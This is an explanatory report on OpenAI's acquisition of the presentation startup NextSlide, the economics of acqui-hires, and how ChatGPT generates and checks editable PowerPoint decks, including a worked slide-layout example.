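# OpenAI's purchase of NextSlide and the office suite inside ChatGPT

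## What did OpenAI buy, and when?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022. A person types a request, and a language model writes the reply. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text. ChatGPT can now also read a user's files, search the web and produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. OpenAI began as a research laboratory, but in 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post for OpenAI that it had also become a product company with hundreds of millions of users.

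An office suite is a set of programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations that share files and accounts. For example, an analyst can move a chart from a spreadsheet into a slide and send colleagues a link to the result, all under one account. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI and the maker of Windows, sells a suite called Microsoft 365. It includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which many companies rely on. Google sells a rival suite, Google Workspace.

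NextSlide was a small startup whose software used AI to make presentations. OpenAI bought it in the first part of 2026 and put its team to work on ChatGPT. The founder, Ahmed Beshry, announced the sale only in August, and in October OpenAI began rolling out a slide editor, ChatGPT Slides. Little about the purchase is on the public record, and some news outlets got its date wrong.

### From notes to an editable deck

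Almost everything on that record about NextSlide's software comes from a farewell note that Beshry posted on the company's website and that the business news site Verdict quoted at length. A user gave the software a short written prompt, notes, a document or research, and it returned a polished presentation that the user could keep editing.

Editability matters because a program can deliver a slide as a picture, which the user can correct only by asking for a new one, or as separate objects (a title, a text box, a chart) that the user can change. Powerdrill's *What Is NextSlide?* (2026) calls editability the harder achievement, saying that many tools generate slides but far fewer produce slides that a person can alter without struggling with the layout. Editing also gave users a partial remedy for a common weakness of such tools, the language model's tendency to make up content. Powerdrill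 has an interest here, since it sells its own tool for turning data into slides and promises that users can trace every number, but the point about editing holds anyway.

It is unclear how well NextSlide did any of this. Beshry wrote the description as the seller, after the sale. The coverage of the deal includes no test of the software and no sample deck, and it does not establish which file format the decks came in.

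Beshry was clearer about the product's purpose. He wrote that a great presentation had "traditionally required hours of work, design experience, or both", and that NextSlide was meant to remove that barrier. He said the aim was never only speed, and that he also wanted more people to be able to present their ideas visually. The product as he described it fits that aim, because software that starts from a user's own notes or research assumes that the user already has something to say and lacks only the skill or time to lay it out. Still, founders often describe their aims this way when they sell a company, and such statements can't be verified.

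The product no longer appeared to be available after the sale. The Next Web's *OpenAI just bought a slide deck startup* reported that the website contained only Beshry's note. Powerdrill checked on August 12 and found no product page and no instructions for existing users on moving their work elsewhere. Beshry thanked "everyone who created a deck" but did not say in the note when the service had closed or what would happen to their files.

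The Next Web called the deal an acqui-hire, meaning a company is bought mainly for its team and its product is usually shut down. The term fits the publicly visible facts, since the team moved to OpenAI and the product disappeared. OpenAI has absorbed other small teams in much the same way.

### The founder's earlier company

Beshry had spent most of the previous decade working on supermarket checkouts, not presentation software. According to his profile on The Org, a directory of company staff, he studied computer science and chemistry at the University of Alberta until 2015 and then co-founded QueueHop, a self-checkout business. In 2016 he attended Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains startups. He next co-founded Caper AI and was its chief business officer. The Org dates Caper to 2015, but in an interview excerpted in Perishable News' *Smart Money* (2024), Beshry said the work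 started in 2016, when he and his colleagues asked more than 150 grocers across New York what their shops needed.

They built a shopping cart that identifies the items customers put in it. Cameras around the cart photograph each item, and a deep learning program (the type of AI that also underlies language models) matches the pictures against a database of more than 20 million products, as Instacart explained when it welcomed the Caper team. Customers do not have to scan barcodes or weigh fruit. A touchscreen on the cart suggests further purchases, and customers pay at the cart instead of at the till. Caper also made checkout counters that use cameras and a weight sensor to recognise items placed on them.

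On October 19, 2021, the North American grocery delivery company Instacart announced that it was buying Caper, whose carts were already in use at Kroger and Wakefern in the United States and at Sobeys in Canada, according to Instacart's press release (2021). The price was $350 million in cash and stock, which made it Instacart's largest acquisition up to that time, according to the trade site Perishable News. Unlike NextSlide, Caper's carts continued under their own name after the sale. Nearly three years later, Instacart was testing them in more grocery chains and planned to distribute thousands by the end of the year (Fortune, 2024).

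Beshry worked at Instacart as a senior director of business development until March 2025 and started NextSlide the next month. These dates, and several below, come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI收购了一家做PPT的创企，刚成立一年多* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI has bought a startup that makes PowerPoint decks, founded just over a year ago"). Its reporters worked from Beshry's LinkedIn profile and his LinkedIn post announcing the sale.

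Fidji Simo held a senior position at the buyer in both of Beshry's sales. She was chief executive of Instacart when it bought Caper, and said in the press release that she was "thrilled to welcome" the Caper team. In 2025 she joined OpenAI to run its applications business, a job that *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) described as covering more than half of the workforce and nearly every commercial activity. In his August post, Beshry thanked her for believing in NextSlide's vision and for welcoming its team to OpenAI. Her presence at both companies probably helps to explain how an obscure startup came to OpenAI's attention, but neither of them has described the negotiations, and Beshry's thanks do not establish that Simo made the decision.

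### March, not August

Beshry lists himself on LinkedIn as founder and chief executive of NextSlide from April 2025 to March 2026, and as an employee of OpenAI from March 2026. In the August post, he wrote that OpenAI had acquired the company earlier in the year and that the news was coming out some months late. 凤凰网 inferred from the profile and the post that the deal closed in or around March.

The inference is reasonable but not certain. A buyer and seller first sign an agreement and then close it, and ownership changes at the closing. In a small private deal, the two steps may happen on the same day or weeks apart, and staff can change employer before, between or after them. The profile therefore shows the month Beshry changed jobs, but not the legal date of the purchase. Simo's schedule also fits a date in early spring. She began a medical leave in April and, as Hinchliffe reported, announced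 in July that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning to her full-time post. If she welcomed the team as a working executive, she probably did so before her leave, but this is weak evidence because she could have welcomed them from home.

The Next Web reported that NextSlide was founded in mid-2025 and was about a year old "at exit", apparently counting back from the August announcement. By the dates on Beshry's profile, he ran it as an independent company for only about eleven months. He wrote in his note that he started "a little over a year ago", which is loose enough to fit an April founding.

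Sources differ by a day on when the purchase was announced. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Picks Up AI Presentation Creator NextSlide* (2026) dated Beshry's LinkedIn post to Friday, August 7, while 凤凰网 gave August 8. Time zones can explain the difference. LinkedIn encodes the time of posting in the long number in each post's link, and the number in the link PYMNTS printed corresponds to 17:34 Universal Time on August 7, which was 10:34 on Friday morning in San Francisco and 1:34 on Saturday morning in Beijing. According to Powerdrill, the technology news site TechCrunch reported the sale on August 8. Most other coverage followed over the next few days.

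Some of that coverage treated the date of the news as the date of the purchase. The Next Web's headline said OpenAI had "just" bought the company. DoNews' *OpenAI收购AI演示文稿公司NextSlide* (2026), a Chinese news item labeled as AI-generated, said OpenAI announced on August 9 that the acquisition was complete. It was Beshry who announced the deal, on August 7, months after it happened. Verdict and PYMNTS both correctly reported that the purchase took place earlier in the year.

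The difference affects what the team could have contributed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its agent for producing finished office files, in July 2026 and began rolling out ChatGPT Slides on October 16. If OpenAI had bought NextSlide in August, the team would have arrived after the first launch and about ten weeks before the second. If its members started when Beshry did, in March, they had about four months before the first launch and seven before the second, long enough to do substantial work on either product. It is unknown whether they did, because Beshry wrote only that the team was "helping build ChatGPT" and named no feature.

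### What the two companies have kept private

Neither OpenAI nor NextSlide has disclosed the price, the closing date, the number of NextSlide's customers or its revenue, if any. Caper's $350 million price is no guide, because Caper was several years old and had hardware in large supermarket chains. Press coverage of the deal mentions no investors in NextSlide, whereas Caper had raised money from Lux Capital, First Round Capital and Y Combinator, among others. Beshry may have funded NextSlide himself or raised a small sum without announcing it.

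The size of the team is unknown too. The closest thing to a staff list is in Beshry's post, where he thanked Brandon M. and W. Matthew Dukes for helping to build the company in its early days. He did not make clear whether either of them went to OpenAI.

A larger unknown is whether OpenAI took over NextSlide's code and built on it, or kept only the people. Beshry said that the NextSlide *team* was now at OpenAI, which suggests the second, but he did not say whether the code was transferred too. Describing ChatGPT's slide features as "NextSlide's technology" is therefore a guess.

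OpenAI itself appears to have made no public statement about the purchase. Powerdrill found none when it looked on August 12, and none seems to have followed. By contrast, when OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show, that April, it published the message Simo had sent to staff the same day, *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (Simo, 2026), which explained the reasons for the deal. All the accounts of the NextSlide purchase trace back to Beshry. As the seller, he is a good source for the fact of the sale, which OpenAI has not contradicted, but a much weaker one for what OpenAI wanted from the company.

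The Next Web presented the purchase as another piece of an office suite that OpenAI was building inside ChatGPT. Powerdrill called this a reasonable guess that the reporting did not support, which was a fair objection in mid-August. About seven weeks later, OpenAI launched a shared workspace with a document editor, and the slide editor came soon after. The Next Web was right that a suite was coming, but OpenAI has not publicly connected any part of it with NextSlide.

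## Why does OpenAI buy companies this small?

OpenAI has not explained why it bought NextSlide, so the best clues are how acqui-hires usually work and what OpenAI did with the other companies it bought.

### What the money pays for

In an acqui-hire, the buyer formally acquires the startup's shares or assets but sets aside most of the price for the staff who will join it, according to Cooley GO's *Acqui-hire basics*, a law firm's 2022 guide for founders. Some of this is retention pay, which employees receive only if they stay for an agreed period. Buyers often quote a price per engineer, which the guide put at between a few hundred thousand and two million dollars.

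At those rates, a small team costs OpenAI very little. Five engineers at $2 million each come to $10 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in spring 2026 (the round's size is from Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*). AI engineers have probably become more expensive since 2022, but even at ten times the price, the sum would be minor.

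Staff and investors have opposite interests in how the buyer divides the money between pay packages and shares. Suppose investors put $4 million into a startup and a buyer offers $10 million, with $7 million for pay packages and $3 million for shares. Investors usually have a right to recover their money before other shareholders receive anything, so they would take the whole $3 million and still lose $1 million. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes acqui-hires as deals in which all shareholders benefit equally, but that applies only to the part of the price that pays for shares. Cooley GO warns that in many of these deals investors get back less than they put in.

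The problem doesn't arise if the founders never took outside money. Cooley GO's *What to know before acquihiring a team* explains that the buyer then only has to offer whatever will persuade the team to sell. NextSlide may never have taken outside money, since it has no publicly known investors.

Many sellers are in trouble. *Acqui-hiring* (Coyle and Polsky, 2013), the first formal legal study of these deals, drew on interviews with Silicon Valley founders, investors, buyers and lawyers. The vast majority of the startups could not have raised another round of funding, according to a summary of the research in Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012). Selling to a famous buyer spared everyone the embarrassment of a liquidation. But the talk show TBPN was profitable and had no outside investors when OpenAI bought it, Axios reported. It is unknown whether NextSlide was struggling.

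The buyer usually closes the product because it wants the engineers to work on something else. Keeping it running would require some of them to fix bugs and answer customers, for revenue that would make little difference to a company of OpenAI's size. NextSlide would also have competed with ChatGPT's own slide features.

### Why not just hire the team?

California law makes it easy to change jobs, so OpenAI could in principle have hired NextSlide's staff without buying the company. Coyle and Polsky asked why buyers so often buy the company instead, and their main answer was social norms. Founders who walk out on their investors may need them for their next company, and a buyer that hires away startups' staff makes enemies too. An acquisition gives the investors something and lets the founders say they sold a business.

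Tax can also favour a sale because, according to Hutchinson, the money an engineer receives for shares counts as a capital gain, not wages. The buyer may also want the startup's patents and code, which it would not get by hiring the staff. None of this makes buying necessary, since companies do hire whole teams directly.

*Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a paper in economic theory, presents a model in which a company can profit from buying a startup just to keep skilled people away from competitors, even if this wastes their talent. The paper calls this talent hoarding and finds it more likely when the buyer dominates its market. Talent hoarding seems a poor explanation for the NextSlide purchase, because OpenAI released a slide editor later the same year and so had an obvious use for people who knew how to build one.

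Large technology companies can also hire a startup's key people and license its technology without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and paid about $650 million, of which $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the mass hiring. Hutchinson calls such a deal a "pracquisition" (practically an acquisition) and argues that buyers use it largely to avoid antitrust review. US law requires companies to notify regulators of acquisitions above certain thresholds and then wait, whereas a licence and job offers can take effect at once. The founders and engineers whom the buyer hires tend to do well, but investors and the remaining employees usually receive far less than they would from a full sale. OpenAI had little reason to structure the NextSlide deal this way, because a purchase that small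 probably fell below the thresholds.

In January 2026 OpenAI hired the three co-founders of Convogo, an AI startup, without acquiring the company's technology or intellectual property, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hires Co-Founders of AI-Powered Tool Convogo*. Convogo's product was due to shut down, so the result for its users was much the same as if OpenAI had bought the company.

### About 25 purchases

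Counts of OpenAI's acquisitions depend partly on whether they include acqui-hires like Convogo. Storyboard18's *OpenAI acquires Convogo team in latest acqui-hire move* (2026) called Convogo OpenAI's ninth acquisition in a year, based on PitchBook data. Pipeline Road's *OpenAI's 2026 Acquisitions Approach 2025 Levels* (2026) used Crunchbase data and counted 17 acquisitions over three years, including eight in 2025 and six in 2026 up to late March.

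That total almost certainly leaves out NextSlide, because its sale was still private. OpenAI has since made or agreed to at least seven more purchases, which brings the number to about 25. One was Northslope, which helps businesses adopt AI. OpenAI's deployment arm does the same kind of work, and Northslope was its second purchase since May, as Dina reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (2026).

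The table compares NextSlide with some of the other companies OpenAI has bought. Two of its sources haven't been cited earlier in this report: Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025), on the maker of Sky, and TechRound's *Which startups have OpenAI acquired so far*.

| Company | Date | Price | Team and product afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
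| io (hardware) | May 2025 | $6.5 billion | Develops devices for OpenAI | The Next Web, Storyboard18 |
| Statsig (product testing) | September 2025 | $1.1 billion | Founder took charge of engineering for ChatGPT; product stayed open to customers | The Next Web, TechRound |
| Roi (personal finance) | October 2025 | Unknown | Product closed | Storyboard18, TechRound |
| Software Applications Inc. (Sky, an AI interface for Macs) | October 2025 | Undisclosed | About a dozen staff joined; technology to go into ChatGPT | Bloomberg Law |
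| NextSlide (presentations) | Around March 2026 | Undisclosed | Team works on ChatGPT; product closed | The Next Web |
| TBPN (talk show) | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Show continues; advertising business to close | Axios |
| Hiro (personal finance) | By May 2026 | Unknown | Team joined OpenAI; product closed | The Next Web |
| Northslope (AI adoption) | July 2026 | Unknown | Joins OpenAI's deployment arm | Dina |

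Simo wrote to staff that bringing in the show TBPN made more sense than trying to recreate what it had built. The same reasoning could apply to NextSlide, whose team had just spent a year on AI presentations.

### Was the office suite bought or built?

The Next Web argued in August that OpenAI was assembling an office suite "one acqui-hire at a time". It said Google was adding AI to the programs it already owned and people work in, while OpenAI had the AI and was buying the programs.

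The article's examples do not support this well. Besides NextSlide, it named io, Statsig, Hiro and Roi, none of which made software for documents, spreadsheets or slides. It also listed ChatGPT's document and file features as parts of the coming suite, but did not trace any of them to a purchase.

Most of OpenAI's other deals had nothing to do with office work either. The largest group served programmers, and in particular Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

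- Astral, whose tools millions of programmers use with the Python language, OpenAI said in its March 2026 announcement.
- Ona, which provides secure online environments where agents can keep working over time, the subject of Mergers & Acquisitions' *OpenAI Acquire Ona to Expand Codex Platform* (2026).
- Pierre, which OpenAI agreed to buy in November. Codex already used its software for browsing files and reviewing changes, according to OpenAI.

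Promptfoo, another March purchase, tests AI systems for security flaws. OpenAI wanted it for Frontier, a platform on which companies build and run "AI coworkers", so the purchase has some relevance to office customers but none to office programs. According to OpenAI, Orchestra Bio, bought in October, helps drug companies coordinate research. In September, OpenAI reportedly paid more than $300 million for the camera startup Glass Imaging to help with its hardware (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Buys Camera Startup Glass Imaging*).

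That leaves a few purchases with a plausible link to the suite, and NextSlide's is the clearest. Sky's software was meant to help AI carry out tasks on a computer, which is useful to an agent that works across someone's files and programs. Crixet, an online editor for scientific papers, became an OpenAI product called Prism. It is the closest of these purchases to a document editor, but it serves researchers who write in a specialist typesetting language, and there is no public evidence that Pages, the suite's document editor, came from it.

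There is better evidence that OpenAI planned the suite itself. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Quietly Designed a Rival To Google Workspace, Microsoft Office*, the technology news site The Information reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had designed features for editing documents together and chatting with colleagues inside ChatGPT. The Star's *Coming soon from Open AI* (2025) added that the tools would let users manage tasks and that OpenAI was already testing them. Holmes, a reporter at The Information, described the work as a prototype in a follow-up, *Is OpenAI About to Spice Up the Productivity App Market?*

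All three accounts depend on the same reporting, and Slashdot noted that OpenAI might never release the features. But 15 months later OpenAI launched a shared workspace with a document editor, much as The Information had described. NextSlide was about two months old when the report appeared, and OpenAI bought it roughly nine months after that, so the plan cannot have originated with NextSlide.

NextSlide may still have contributed a good deal to the slide editor. The features reported in 2025 were shared documents, chat and tasks, so presentations may have been a later addition for which OpenAI needed specialists. It is also hard to separate buying from building when the people came through acquisitions. Vijaye Raji has overseen engineering for ChatGPT since September 2025, and anything his engineers wrote after that counts as in-house work, but he joined OpenAI when it bought Statsig, the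 company he founded.

Based on public evidence, OpenAI built most of the suite itself and hired some of the people who worked on it through acquisition. This conclusion could change, because the NextSlide deal stayed private for about five months and OpenAI may have bought other office startups in deals that are still unannounced.

### Closed products and early departures

Users often lose the product they were using after these deals. Fast AI Jobs' *AI's Middle Layer Is Collapsing* sorted 15 of OpenAI's purchases by what happened to the product and found that eight had shut down. Three were open-source projects that OpenAI had promised to keep open, two had gone into OpenAI's own products, one was operating independently and one was still in development. Fast AI Jobs is a recruitment site and not a strong source, but Storyboard18 separately lists three of the same closures: Roi, Context.ai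 and Crossing Minds.

Users received different amounts of notice. Customers of Rockset, a database company that OpenAI bought in 2024, had 90 days to move systems their businesses ran on, according to Fast AI Jobs. Users of Multi, an app for working together on a shared screen, had 30 days. Roi closed in October 2025 and deleted its customers' data, TechRound reported. A short deadline is probably less harmful for a presentation tool such as NextSlide than for a database, if users can download their decks in a format that other programs open.

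Programmers have had better terms. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026), Pierre's customers can keep using its code storage service after the sale closes, while OpenAI works to bring the features into Codex. Pierre's open-source projects will also stay open, according to the same article. OpenAI has a commercial reason to treat the people who rely on these tools well, since it wants them as Codex customers.

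The buyer can lose too, if the people it paid for leave. Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* describes research by Daniel Kim, then a doctoral candidate at MIT. Kim found that 33 percent of workers who joined a company through a startup acquisition left within a year, compared with 12 percent of regular hires with similar skills and experience. At those rates, a team of 12, about the size of Sky's, would lose four people in the first year instead of one or two.

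One likely reason is that acquired workers did not choose their new employer. A regular hire and a company vet each other first, whereas an acquired worker may end up in a culture that doesn't suit them. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of Kim's study, tests this explanation.

The study covers 230,000 acquired workers and 3,700 acquisitions in US census data, according to Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*. But the data end in 2011 and cover startup acquisitions in general, including many in which the buyer mainly wanted a product. Staff in an acqui-hire may stay longer because much of their money depends on it, or leave as soon as the last retention payment arrives. There is no public record of how many people OpenAI has kept from the companies it bought, or whether anyone from NextSlide has left.

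## How does ChatGPT turn notes into a slide deck?

A PowerPoint file consists mostly of text that describes what goes where on each slide, so ChatGPT can make a deck by writing code that creates the file. It can then turn the slides into pictures, inspect them and correct mistakes. OpenAI has published instructions for its models that cover most of these steps, but it has not explained how ChatGPT Slides, its own slide editor, works internally.

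### Why slides are harder than prose

A language model has to plan for space when it makes a slide, because a slide has a fixed size. In a report, the word processor breaks the lines and adds pages as needed, but on a slide, a sentence that is ten words too long may spill out of its box, over the chart below it or off the slide. *ReDeck* (2026), a paper on turning documents into slides, lists overflow, overlap, clipping and objects placed off the slide as faults that are hard to trace and repair.

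The model can't detect these faults as it writes because another program draws the slide later. The model outputs the words and the position of each box, but the width of the words depends on the font. A person who drags a text box across a slide sees the result immediately.

Making a deck also requires more selection than writing a report. The writer has to divide an argument into slides that each make a point, and decide which evidence to leave out. When text is shortened, a figure can lose the qualification that made it accurate. *PresentBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on making decks from source documents, found that the systems still had trouble with layout, design and staying faithful to the sources.

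The objects have to stay editable too, so the model can't avoid these layout problems by delivering each slide as a single picture.

### What a PPTX file contains

PPTX, PowerPoint's file format, is a compressed folder. A user can see the files inside by changing the extension from .pptx to .zip and opening it. Most of them are XML, a text format that puts labelled tags around each piece of content. Each slide has its own XML file, and separate files hold the design that the slides share.

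The slide master sets the fonts, colours and background for the whole deck. Each layout under it sets the arrangement for a particular kind of slide, such as a title above two columns. A layout contains placeholders, which are areas reserved for a title, body text or a picture. Each slide uses one layout and fills in its placeholders.

Slides inherit any formatting they don't specify. If a title has no font or position of its own, PowerPoint takes them from the layout, or from the master if the layout has none either. A company can therefore change the heading font in every such title by editing the master once. A program can also ignore the placeholders and put each title in a separate text box with its own fixed font. The slides look the same, but later changes to the master won't affect those titles.

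Every text box, arrow, table, picture and chart on a slide has a position and a size. PowerPoint measures both in units of 1/914,400 of an inch, so a box that starts 0.6 inches from the left edge has a horizontal coordinate of 548,640. Tools for making slides usually accept inches and convert them.

A live chart normally stores its data in an Excel workbook inside the PPTX file. A user can open the workbook from PowerPoint and change 1.4 to 1.5, and the bar will grow. Animations are stored separately, in a list in the slide's XML that identifies each object by a number. If a program replaces an object with a new one, its animation may stop working even though the slide looks unchanged.

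A picture of a slide has none of this structure. *SLIDEFORGE* (2026), a paper on editing slides with AI, includes a prompt for rebuilding slide images as PPTX files with Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic. The prompt forbids pasting the whole image onto a blank slide. Such a file would look perfect in PowerPoint but contain only one object. The prompt requires real text boxes and allows pictures only for parts the model can't rebuild, such as photographs, logos and some charts.

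### How the model builds and checks a deck

The best evidence about OpenAI's method comes from its skills. *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI* (Willison, 2025) describes a skill as a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model can read before a particular kind of task. OpenAI's *slides* skill is for making and editing PPTX files. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT Slides uses it, so the skill is evidence of how OpenAI's models can make decks, but the editor may work differently.

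ChatGPT starts with the user's sources. OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work* asks users to attach them, name the output format and state what must stay unchanged, such as branding or slide order. It does not explain how the model chooses which facts from a long document to put on slides.

OpenAI recommends deciding on the story before making any slides. OpenAI Academy's *Skill Lab* (2026), a training session on presentations, included a deck plan for this purpose. In OpenAI's *Creating slides and docs*, ChatGPT first turns a meeting transcript into a document, the user checks it against the transcript, and ChatGPT then makes slides from the approved version. This extra step is sensible because a wrong figure is easier to find in a short document than in a finished deck.

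If the user asks for a deck immediately, the model has to plan it without that help. For decks that follow an existing Google Slides template, the instructions in OpenAI's *Google Slides* have the model record each planned slide's role in the story and the template slide or layout it will use. The model should choose by the amount of text and the type of evidence, as well as by appearance. For example, a template slide built around a large photograph is a poor choice for a list of decisions, because removing the photograph leaves a hole. The model presumably makes a similar plan for a new PowerPoint deck, but OpenAI's *slides* skill does not spell one out.

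Under the *slides* skill, the model then writes JavaScript that builds the deck with PptxGenJS, an open-source library for making PowerPoint files. One command might add a text box with specific words, font and position. OpenAI tells the model to use PowerPoint's own charts for simple bar, line and pie charts so that people can edit them later. If the library can't draw a diagram well, the model can add it as an SVG, a drawing that stays sharp at any size but contains no chart data.

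Some research systems give the model less freedom. *PPTBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand slide layout, provides 17 basic functions for changing a slide. In *SeaSlides* (2026), Fang, Wu and Zhang have the model write only structured content, such as a heading or a set of chart values, while templates control layout and style. They argue that long technical decks become fragile when a model makes every drawing decision, whereas ordinary templates are regular but hard to adapt. Nous Research's *Powerpoint Skill*, made for its Hermes agent, can build decks from JSON, a common text format for structured data. ChatGPT Slides may well store its decks as structured data too, since several people can edit the same deck at once, but this is a guess.

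Once the file exists, a script converts each slide into an image, and the model inspects the images. In December 2025, Willison found instructions for a similar check inside ChatGPT, though they covered PDFs and Word documents, not slides. When he asked for a PDF about the kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot, ChatGPT detected black squares in the heading, inferred that the font lacked the letters with lines over them, and switched to another font. The PDF took just over eleven minutes, which Willison attributed to the model repeatedly checking its work.

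Scripts can find some faults without images. OpenAI's *slides* skill checks for overlapping objects, objects outside the slide and missing fonts, and the model must fix any unintended overlaps before it delivers the deck. According to another listing of the skill, OpenAI's *Slides*, the font check reports only which fonts LibreOffice, a free office suite, would use. The images probably come from LibreOffice as well, so a line that fits in the model's image may still wrap in PowerPoint.

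*ReDeck* gives the AI feedback from the drawn slide after every edit, which makes faults easier to trace. Many slide agents rewrite a whole slide or deck before they look at it, and by then it is hard to tell which change caused a problem. A separate AI critic in ReDeck comments on content and design after each round, and a final check blocks decks with serious layout faults. In the paper's tests with models from three companies, this method consistently did better than existing slide agents. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the timing of the feedback mattered.

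Frequent checks also take time, and OpenAI seems to have decided that fewer are worthwhile. An apparently older copy of the Google Slides skill, *Google Slides*, treats speed as unimportant and requires a new image of each slide after every batch of changes to that slide. The newer instructions tell the model to finish all the slides first, inspect them together and make no more than two rounds of repairs. That should be faster, but a fault that survives the second round can reach the user. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the model worked for 13 minutes on a seven-slide deck and made previews before exporting it.

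### A meeting note becomes three slides

Suppose a sales manager has a one-page note from a quarterly meeting. The figures here are invented. Third-quarter sales were $4.2 million, up from $3.75 million in the second quarter. The North region sold $1.9 million, South $1.4 million and West $0.9 million. The rest of the note covers a staffing discussion, which ended with a decision to fill two vacant sales posts in West by January.

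The manager attaches the note and asks for three slides for the company's directors. A suitable outline would be:

1. Sales rose 12% to $4.2 million. The slide compares the two quarterly totals.
2. North brought in 45% of sales. A bar chart shows the three regions.
3. West will fill two sales posts by January. The slide gives the decision and asks the directors to approve the cost.

The note gives neither percentage, so the model has to calculate both. Sales grew by 12% because 4.2 divided by 3.75 is 1.12, and North's share is 1.9 divided by 4.2, or about 45%. The regional figures also add up to the total of $4.2 million. The last slide asks the directors for approval, which is not in the note, and checking the calculations would not reveal this mistake. The manager should catch it in the outline, where it takes seconds to remove.

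The model's first version of the second slide might look like this as structured data. Positions and sizes are in inches, on a slide 13.33 inches wide and 7.5 inches high, and the font size is in points.

```json
{
  "slide": 2,
  "layout": "Title and chart",
  "title": {
    "text": "North brought in 45% of sales, while vacant posts held back sales in the West region",
    "x": 0.6, "y": 0.4, "width": 12.1, "height": 0.8,
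    "font_size": 32
  },
  "chart": {
    "type": "bar",
    "labels": ["North", "South", "West"],
    "values": [1.9, 1.4, 0.9],
    "unit": "$ million",
    "x": 0.6, "y": 1.3, "width": 12.1, "height": 5.6
  }
}
```

The title is too long to fit on one line. At 32 points, letters average roughly 16 points wide, about half the font size. The box is 12.1 inches wide, and its side margins leave 11.9 inches, or 857 points, for the text. About 53 characters fit on a line, so the 84-character title wraps onto a second.

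A two-line title at this size is about 1.07 inches high. It starts just below the top of the box and ends about 1.5 inches down the slide. The chart starts at 1.3 inches, so the second line of the title overlaps the top of the chart.

A simple overlap check could miss this fault because the boxes don't touch. The title's box ends at 1.2 inches and the chart's begins at 1.3, and only the text crosses the gap. The model would see the fault in an image of the slide, and could also find it by measuring the text. *slide-skill*, a set of instructions that refers to OpenAI's helper scripts, includes a function that calculates how tall a box must be for a given font size and number of lines.

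The model could shrink the title to fit on one line, but at about 20 points it would look out of place beside the titles on the other slides. The older Google Slides instructions recommend at least 32 points for titles when there is no template, and advise cutting words before reducing the size. The newer ones allow a small reduction, but never below 12 points for body text.

PowerPoint can shrink text automatically, but OpenAI tells the model not to use that option in PptxGenJS. OpenAI doesn't explain why in the skill, but the reason is probably that the library only turns the setting on, and PowerPoint doesn't calculate the new size until someone edits the text. A title that was too large would still be too large when the slide opened.

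The better correction is to replace the title and leave everything else alone:

```json
"text": "North brought in 45% of third-quarter sales"
```

The new title has 43 characters and fits on one line. It also removes an unsupported claim. According to the note, West had two vacant posts, but the model made up the claim that they held back sales. A layout check would not have found this error because it only measures boxes. OpenAI Academy's *Plan, prepare, and lead presentations* (2026) recommends asking ChatGPT to finish with a checklist of the claims and sources that a person needs to review. This helps only if the person then compares the claims with the original note.

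### A new file, an open deck or ChatGPT's own editor

The sales manager could make these slides in three ways. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, can create a new PPTX file. ChatGPT can also add slides to a deck already open in PowerPoint, or the manager can work in ChatGPT Slides and export the result.

To make a new file, the manager can attach an old deck as a reference and ask ChatGPT to keep its slide master and section order but replace the content. To reuse the format every quarter, the manager can save the deck as a template, which also includes instructions for filling it in.

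A model can follow a template in two ways. It can copy the original file and fill in its placeholders, which keeps the company's slide master. OpenAI's Google Slides instructions use this method. Or it can build a new file that imitates the template's appearance, which *slide-skill* requires for everything except quick edits, even when the user supplies a template. An imitation can look right without being connected to the company's slide master. OpenAI's help page does not make clear which method ChatGPT Work uses for PowerPoint.

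ChatGPT Work can also update an existing file. In a demonstration recorded for OpenAI Academy's *Make Work Flow* (2026), OpenAI employee Karthik Narayanan gave it an eight-slide finance deck and a newer financial model, both containing made-up data. He first asked it to list the changes each slide needed without editing anything. ChatGPT then updated all eight slides, keeping the text, tables and charts editable, and logged each old and new figure with its source cells in the spreadsheet. Narayanan had prepared the results in advance to save time, and OpenAI chose the example, so the demonstration shows that such an update is possible but not how often it works.

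The add-in suits a deck that is mostly finished. It puts ChatGPT in a PowerPoint sidebar, where a user can ask for one new slide in the deck's style and tell it to leave the neighbouring slides unchanged. OpenAI promises in *ChatGPT for PowerPoint* to preserve the editable structure of slides but does not explain how the add-in makes its changes. PowerPoint add-ins are generally web pages that read and change the open file through commands Microsoft provides, such as adding a slide with a certain layout or replacing the text in a shape. ChatGPT's add-in probably sends the relevant slides to the model, which chooses the commands for the add-in to run.

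If so, the add-in should preserve more of an existing deck than a rebuilt file would, because it changes only the objects named in the commands. But OpenAI warns that new or edited slides may not match the template perfectly, and that some advanced work with charts, shapes and formatting may not be possible. During the add-in's beta in May 2026, the company also warned about font handling, according to the technology site Thurrott. OpenAI advises users to duplicate important files before they start, and notes that Microsoft may be able to read a deck opened with the add-in.

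In ChatGPT Slides, the manager can change text, images, shapes, tables and charts by hand. The manager can also select one object and describe a change, or request changes to the whole deck, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Slides* (2026). The manager can present the deck from ChatGPT without converting it to PowerPoint. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the web version exports to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides, and the desktop app can open the deck in PowerPoint or Keynote, Apple's presentation program. The export is a copy, so if a colleague later corrects a figure in ChatGPT, the exported file keeps the old one.

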